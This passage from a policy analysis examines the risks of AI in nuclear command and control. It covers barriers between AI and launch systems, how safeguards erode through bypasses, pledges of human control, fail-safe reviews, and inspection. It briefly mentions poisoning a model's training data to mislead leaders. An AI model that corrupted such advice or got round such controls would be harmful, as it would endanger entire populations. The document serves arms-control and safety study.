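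Publications from the partner organisations suggest some options. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automatic firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. It does not explain how a firebreak would detect such actions, which would be easy for a command to open a missile lock but nearly impossible for a misleading paragraph in an intelligence summary. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), from the November issue of its journal, calls more generally for agreements that turn human launch authority into operational safeguards.

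In a September speech to the Association, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) separates nuclear command, which is the exercise of authority by people, from the hardware and software that make it possible. Advanced AI can affect both, in very different ways. Engineers can put locks and one-way links in the hardware, but they have no equivalent safeguard for the commander's mind. As in his earlier article, Shanahan worries most about what AI leads commanders to believe, and he now adds that AI increasingly acts on their behalf.

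The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes testing both AI models and the people who operate them. Five US defence and energy bodies would write a standard assessment for AI used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and in maintaining nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's AI office and US Strategic Command would carry it out. They would measure how often a model invents information, using realistic and probably secret data. They would also observe operators using the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on both the model and its operators. The Pentagon's research agency and its AI office would join the council that oversees the nuclear arsenal, which currently has no members chosen for their knowledge of AI.

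These tests would measure how often barriers fail, which a count of barriers does not. If tired officers accept a false report four times in ten, they are a poor barrier, even if the diagram shows them as one. But the memo is mostly about the model and its users, with little on the paths between systems. It also sets no failure rate at which the Pentagon would have to reject a system, so an assessment could easily become just a record of risks that somebody accepted.

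### Why blocking commands does not block false beliefs

A leader could start a war by mistake even if every barrier in the redesigned warning chain works. Like the head of state with the private chatbot, the leader might believe a mistaken AI summary and order conventional strikes on a neighbour. The barriers would let the order through because it is genuine, and the AI's error would have reached the leader through an intelligence office that the diagram does not show.

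The nuclear locks would still work in the invented state, since they open only after an explosion. Most nuclear-armed states would refuse such locks because they want to be able to use the weapons first or on warning of an attack. Without the locks, the leader's doubt might be the last barrier to launch, and that doubt depends on what he has read. An enemy without any access to the weapons could also target the leader's beliefs directly by corrupting the data a model learns from. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* mentions this danger.

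Engineering can help a little. Software can label every paragraph that a model wrote and link it to the original report. A planning program can treat two assessments as one piece of evidence if both came from the same model. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) finds AI most beneficial in narrow roles with built-in redundancy and oversight. A model that only sorts radar echoes can mislead its users about far less than one that summarises a whole crisis. However, advisers may not read the original report even when a label links to it, and an analyst can repeat a model's claim in his own words without the label. Preventing false beliefs depends mostly on rival advisers, training and habits of argument, which an inspector cannot verify from a wiring diagram.

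### How removed links come back

A system that passes the test on its first day may fail it a few years later. Someone brings in a laptop to update the software on an isolated AI system. The supplier asks for a connection so it can diagnose faults remotely, at first only for the weekend. Officers get tired of copying codes by hand, so a technician writes a script to do it. Each person saves some trouble and sees that two other barriers are still in place.

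In 2017, attackers put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the equipment meant to work when everything else fails. They reached the controllers over the plant's network. A physical key on each controller could have blocked new programs, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed them. The controllers shut the plant down, which led its owners to discover the attack.

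Even nuclear forces may have bypassed their own safeguards. Blair, the former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the locks were part of the design but would not have stopped anyone who knew the code.

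Small lapses add up quickly if nobody looks for them. Suppose each of three barriers has a 5 per cent chance every year of acquiring a bypass, independently of the others. If the bypasses stay, the chance that all three barriers have one after ten years is about 6 per cent (0.40³). If inspectors find and remove every bypass at the end of each year, the chance that all three barriers are ever bypassed at once during the decade is only about one in 800. Regular inspection therefore reduces the risk far more than adding a fourth barrier, which would only lower the 6 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. The inspectors also need to come from outside the unit, since the people who added a bypass usually had a reason they found convincing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends reviews of this general kind, updated for AI,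 in every nuclear-armed country.

### What separation costs

Separation gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. Saltini lists the gains armed forces hope for, such as faster vetting of possible launches, earlier detection of preparations in satellite images and quicker comparison of responses. If two crews have to confirm each alarm from unprocessed data, the warning is only as fast as the slower crew. A state can keep part of the benefit by letting the AI alert officers without counting its report as confirmation. The officers would then start looking sooner but still rely on their own evidence.

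Separation takes time that a state may not have. If separate crews and a handwritten code took four minutes, the leader in the rough calculation of flight times would have eight minutes instead of 12 to decide about a land-based missile. He could not respond to one from a nearby submarine before it landed, with or without the AI. The invented state gave up launch on warning entirely, because its locks stay closed until there is an explosion. If it had insisted on firing before impact, it could have relied only on its satellites and radars, and the report path could have had no more than two barriers.

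Every barrier that can stop a false order can also stop a real one. If the satellite crew, the radar crew and the detectors must all confirm an attack, and each independently misses a real one 1 time in 50, the state would fail to retaliate about 6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98³). A 6 per cent chance of escaping retaliation would not lead a sensible enemy to start a nuclear war, but an enemy could improve that chance by bombing the radars, jamming the links or killing the officer with the safe. Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from ashore because a surprise attack might kill whoever held it. Their crews rely instead on procedure and the agreement of several officers.

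A state whose weapons can survive a first strike has time for slow and careful checks. A small nuclear state with a few missiles in known places has the most to lose from waiting, so it will be the hardest to persuade to adopt them.

For the United States, the cost of separation depends partly on timing, because engineers can build separate displays and one-way links into new equipment far more cheaply than they can add them later. The country is replacing or modernising nearly every part of its nuclear forces, at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. The contracts for this work will also bring in most of the new AI.

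## What law, doctrine and international agreement would have to do

Engineers can put a barrier between an AI system and a missile, but only a law, a standing order or an agreement can stop a later commander from removing it. So far, most nuclear-armed governments that have addressed the problem have made only a vague promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. SIPRI finds that states have not agreed on what human control means or which actions it has to cover.

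### Human control with four minutes to decide

In a hypothetical crisis, a leader has four minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and his only information is a one-page, AI-written summary reporting an incoming attack.

A human is "in the loop" if a machine cannot act until a person approves. The leader meets this definition because no missile will launch unless he orders it. The definition does not depend on what he knows when he gives the order.

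A human is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself and a person can stop it, as with a Patriot battery in automatic mode. If a computer had already started a four-minute countdown to launch, the leader would still be on the loop because he could cancel it in seconds, even though the summary would give him no reason to.

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding of these phrases. Campaigners against autonomous weapons began using it in about 2013, because they thought someone who just presses a button on a machine's advice is not really in control. In most versions, the person must understand the system, have enough time and information to judge, and answer for the result. The leader would probably fail this test, since he has nothing to compare the summary with. But there is no agreed minimum amount of time or number of sources, so a government could still claim that he had passed.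 The Nuclear Threat Initiative also considers it unclear what would count as meaningful control if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments.

The leader's approval is a weak safeguard because he cannot tell a false summary from a true one. If the two read alike, he will reject both equally often, so a leader cautious enough to reject 30 per cent of false alarms would also reject 30 per cent of real ones. He could do better if he could telephone a radar crew who see only their own unprocessed data. If the crew reported missiles in 98 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms, and he retaliated only when they reported missiles, he would reject 95 per cent of false alarms and only 2 per cent of real ones. A legal definition of human control would therefore be much more useful if it required at least one source of evidence that bypasses the AI, and enough time to consult that source.

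### What nuclear-armed states have promised

| State | Public position | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Does not define "in the loop" |
| Britain and France | Keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022, with the United States) | Does not list the actions |
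| China | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) | Covers only the decision |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" (2026) | Describes current practice and forbids nothing |
| India, Pakistan and Israel | Apparently no comparable formal pledge | |
| North Korea | A 2022 law orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers nuclear command | May mean officers with advance orders, or a machine |

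The Chinese position comes from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024. The two leaders made a political statement, and neither government has explained how it would put that statement into practice. The Trump administration kept the principle, making its own version of the promise in a 2026 report on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions". That wording would rule out a computer that launches by itself, but it does not cover what the president reads before deciding. As a statement of policy, the section also carries no penalty.

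Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 act on 10 June. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December, so Congress could still drop the Senate committee's clause before the act becomes law.

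International bodies have achieved less. In resolution 80/23 of December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command under human control, but its resolutions are not binding. The NPT review conference of 2026 ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, blames the treaty's five nuclear-armed members, which removed every passage committing them to start disarmament negotiations. He also points out that the United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI, which was open to other governments.

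Even if every state kept its promises, most of the links through which AI could contribute to a nuclear war would remain. The American, British and French promise seems to go furthest because it covers "informing" a decision, which could include intelligence summaries. But an analyst who forwards an AI summary to the president would satisfy it, because the analyst is a human in the loop. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was now "integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, a use that does not breach any of the promises.

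The promises also leave out conventional headquarters, automatic weapons near a rival's forces, and power and telephone networks. States may also define nuclear command, control and communications differently. According to SIPRI, China uses the term mainly for software for technical command systems, while the United States includes the infrastructure for monitoring events and planning. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications could therefore cover an American warning centre but not its Chinese equivalent.

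The promises still have some value because they make it harder for a government to build a fully automatic version of Perimeter openly and give an officer grounds to object if someone proposes one. They require governments to give up almost nothing, which is probably why governments were willing to make them.

### Fail-safe reviews, reports and audits

A fail-safe review is a thorough, independent check that a government repeats at intervals to find how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. It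 wants new reviews to cover intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as command.

The best argument for these reviews is that a state can carry one out alone, without trusting a rival or revealing secrets, although a secret review does nothing to reassure a rival. AI may also change too quickly for them. If a review takes place every five years and a supplier updates its model every three months, the armed forces will use about 20 versions between reviews. A ministry could deal with this by requiring a shorter review whenever someone changes the model or adds a link. Finding reviewers is harder, because few people understand both advanced models and nuclear operations.

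Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports from the military on how it uses AI in nuclear operations. He suggests that states report to a standing international group of experts. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, though only within the United States.

Publishing reports of near misses can do a lot of good. Researchers still learn from the two investigations that Congress published into the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A published fault also shows an enemy where to attack, though armed forces could reduce this risk by publishing late or leaving out details. Units may hide mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors can usually avoid a penalty. Without similar protection,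 the number of reported incidents could fall just because people had stopped reporting them.

### Rules for buyers and limits set by companies

A defence ministry has the most power over a supplier before signing a contract. The Senate draft would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, stop them and switch to manual control, and that the systems record how they select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These requirements would help define the Pentagon's existing rule of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, by Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), still finds important gaps in what Congress has proposed.

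Enforcement may be weak. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. Officials may also lack the knowledge to write good rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who repeatedly observed that policymakers don't understand current models well enough. It suggests starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance and preventing them from gradually expanding into more sensitive ones. That is sensible, but a purchasing rule will not cover an analyst who drafts a nuclear briefing with the AI program he uses for everything else.

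Companies can also set their own limits, and a 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon tested their power to do so. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop working with it and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

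Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon lawfully designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to buy from another company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the defence secretary had acted lawfully under a supply-chain security act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has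 reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Limits set by AI companies have some advantages, because the developer usually knows the model's faults better than the customer does and can act much faster than Congress. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought AI companies should refuse to let their systems have authority over nuclear launches. But a company can change its policy when its owners or finances change, and many people would object to a private firm deciding how an elected government fights. Kimball thinks governments cannot count on the people who run these companies.

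A company's limit also works only if every supplier with an adequate model has the same limit. If each of five companies had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous request, the chance that all five would refuse would be 33 per cent (0.8⁵). An army could also run a model that anyone can download. Company limits can therefore delay a dangerous use, and perhaps make it public, but they probably cannot prevent it.

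### Giving up launch on warning

A state that gives up launch on warning would wait until it had confirmed nuclear explosions before retaliating. Its leader would no longer have to decide within a missile's flight time, and a false alarm would become evident when nothing exploded. This would do more than any other measure here to reduce the chance that an AI error leads to a nuclear launch, because it gives leaders time whatever the error is. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation, though his recommendation does not depend on AI.

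The United States could give up firing on a warning with less risk than most nuclear-armed states. Even if an attack destroyed all of its roughly 400 land-based missiles, it would still have hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea. Critics reply that the chance to destroy the land-based missiles might tempt an enemy to attack, that a first strike could also kill the leaders and cut communications, and that submarines may not stay hidden forever. These are good reasons to protect communications and build several kinds of force, but they do not show that firing on a warning is safer.

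A state with a few missiles in known places may lose its ability to retaliate if it gives up launch on warning, and fear of a rival's AI may push it toward launch on warning instead.

A change of plan is also easy to reverse and impossible for a rival to see. A state could make the change visible by storing warheads away from its missiles, but in a crisis both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and each would see the other's trucks as preparation for an attack. A president can avoid this problem by deciding not to launch on warning and telling the officers who write the plans, but that would convince nobody abroad.

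### Crisis communication

A leader who can reach the other side can try to correct a false impression. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. The two armies already had a hotline, so the failure had more to do with habit and willingness than with equipment.

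Better equipment would still help when networks fail. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting mentioned CATALINK, a proposed link between governments that is meant to keep working in a crisis. One of them argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can itself calm a crisis. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy aims for speed instead, since it treats AI adoption as a race.

A hotline is much more useful early in a crisis than after a warning. Four minutes is too short to find the other leader, get an interpreter and decide whether to believe what he says, especially since an enemy launching a real attack would also say it was a mistake. But six hours of rising alerts would give two leaders time to explain what their forces were doing. They would have to agree beforehand that an unexpected act by an automated system is a reason to call, and that somebody will answer.

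### The UN talks and the EU's AI Act

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on weapons that can identify and attack targets with varying degrees of autonomy, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November 2026, the governments in the UN talks agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

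These talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join. Binding rules could reduce the danger of a clash between automatic weapons, a danger that no current nuclear promise addresses. But they would do little about software that recommends targets to a person unless negotiators extended them well beyond weapons that act by themselves.

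The European Union's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. If a company sells the same model to an army and a power company, the act applies to the power company's use.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its developer must then assess the risks, keep logs, design it so that people can override or stop it, and help those people stay aware of automation bias. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

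The act would probably apply to software whose failure could injure people at a waterworks. It is less clear whether software that forecasts electricity demand counts as a safety component. Assessments under the act mainly cover one system at a time, so they could miss errors that many utilities share because they use the same model. Still, a more reliable civilian grid would make some command systems slightly safer, even though the act excludes them.

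### What an inspector could observe

Arms inspectors have traditionally verified agreements by counting and measuring objects. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that experts can independently check such measurements against objective standards. Researchers have no comparable way to show that an AI system will not cause harm, because they do not yet understand how models work internally well enough to convince one another.

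An inspector who only wants to know what a model is connected to has an easier job, because some of the evidence is physical.

| Question | Missiles | Links from AI to launch equipment |
|---|---|---|
| How many are there? | Satellites can count silos | The inspector depends on the state's own diagrams |
| Is this one allowed? | Measure its size or radiation | Trace the cables and check that a one-way link has no return fibre |
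| Has it changed since the last visit? | Check seals and serial numbers | Check seals on cabinets and compare software fingerprints |
| How long would it take to cheat? | Months or years to build a missile | Minutes to plug in a cable |
| What might stay hidden? | Missiles in secret storage | Radio links, memory sticks and advice that people read |

A software fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a program. Changing even one character of the program changes the hash, so an inspector could confirm that the software is the same as last year without reading it. But the inspector would have to trust the computer that calculates the hash, and a matching hash does not show that the program is safe.

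Random checks would catch only some violations. If a state had secretly connected AI to five of its 250 command systems, inspectors who picked 20 systems at random would have a 34 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the five. They could still miss the violation, because a technician could unplug the connection after they landed in the country but before they reached the site.

The time it takes to cheat matters more than the difficulty of counting. If a state secretly restarts missile production, its rivals have months to notice and respond. An agreement on AI could create a similar delay by requiring barriers that take weeks to undo. For example, launch equipment might have no socket for a network cable, or bypassing a lock might require new parts from a factory. Inspectors could also watch an exercise to see whether the satellite and radar crews report separately, but they could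 not establish how much a leader relies on a summary he reads in private.

States have strong reasons to refuse such visits. A diagram that shows inspectors how orders reach the missiles would also show an enemy which links to cut. In the crisis games on nuclear command, most teams that had a cyber weapon against the other side's launch system used it. States with weaknesses in their command systems would be the most reluctant to admit inspectors. Visits could also undermine Washington's efforts to keep rivals uncertain about when it would launch. Inspectors could work with less access, for example by checking sealed cabinets and cables but not software. They could also examine spare equipment, though the host might have prepared it for the inspection.

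*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. It recommends confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Two governments could brief each other on how they conduct fail-safe reviews. Such measures are worth trying, but they would not expose a government determined to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

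### If one state decouples alone

Without verification, a government that separates AI from its strategic decisions has to consider that its rivals may not do the same. In that case, its warning would be slower, its leader would have less time, and an enemy might believe it could strike before the state responded. SIPRI reports that fear of being left behind may push states to automate more of their nuclear forces. This is a serious objection to separation, but its strength depends heavily on what weapons the state has.

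The next table compares two invented states. The figures are yearly chances, first with AI closely linked to nuclear decisions and then after decoupling.

| | Many submarines | Few missiles in known places |
|---|---|---|
| War by mistake | 0.20%, then 0.05% | 0.20%, then 0.05% |
| Attack because deterrence is weaker | 0.01%, then 0.02% | 0.10%, then 0.40% |
| Total | 0.21%, then 0.07% | 0.30%, then 0.45% |

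Decoupling cuts the total risk to a third for the state with submarines, even if nobody else does the same. The objection is right about the state with a few exposed missiles, which becomes less safe. That state would do better to make its missiles harder to destroy before it decouples. Its rival has some reason to help, for example by not deploying weapons that threaten those missiles, because a war started by mistake would hit the rival too.

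For the same reason, a state that copies a rival's dangerous automation adds to the total risk instead of cancelling out the rival's share. If two states each have a 0.20 per cent yearly chance of starting a war by mistake, the total is about 0.40 per cent. If one of them decouples and lowers its own chance to 0.05 per cent, the total falls to 0.25 per cent. That is half the reduction both could achieve together, and it does not depend on the other state joining.

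Speed is more valuable in conventional war, where an army that finds targets in minutes may defeat one that takes hours. A government could keep most of the military benefit of AI by using it in conventional headquarters and excluding it only from nuclear decisions. But the Pentagon is making that separation harder. Its 2022 strategy for connecting the armed services' command systems includes linking nuclear command to the same network. This further entangles conventional and nuclear systems, and Kimball warns that badly configured software for conventional operations could cause an accidental nuclear launch.

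One state's restraint can also encourage another's. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and take its bombers off alert. He did not wait for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The exchange included no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not finishing its part. The two governments were on unusually good terms at the time. Relations are much worse now, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. A government that wants to repeat the exchange could start with a step worth taking even if no rival follows, such as giving its leader a second source of evidence that does not pass through AI.
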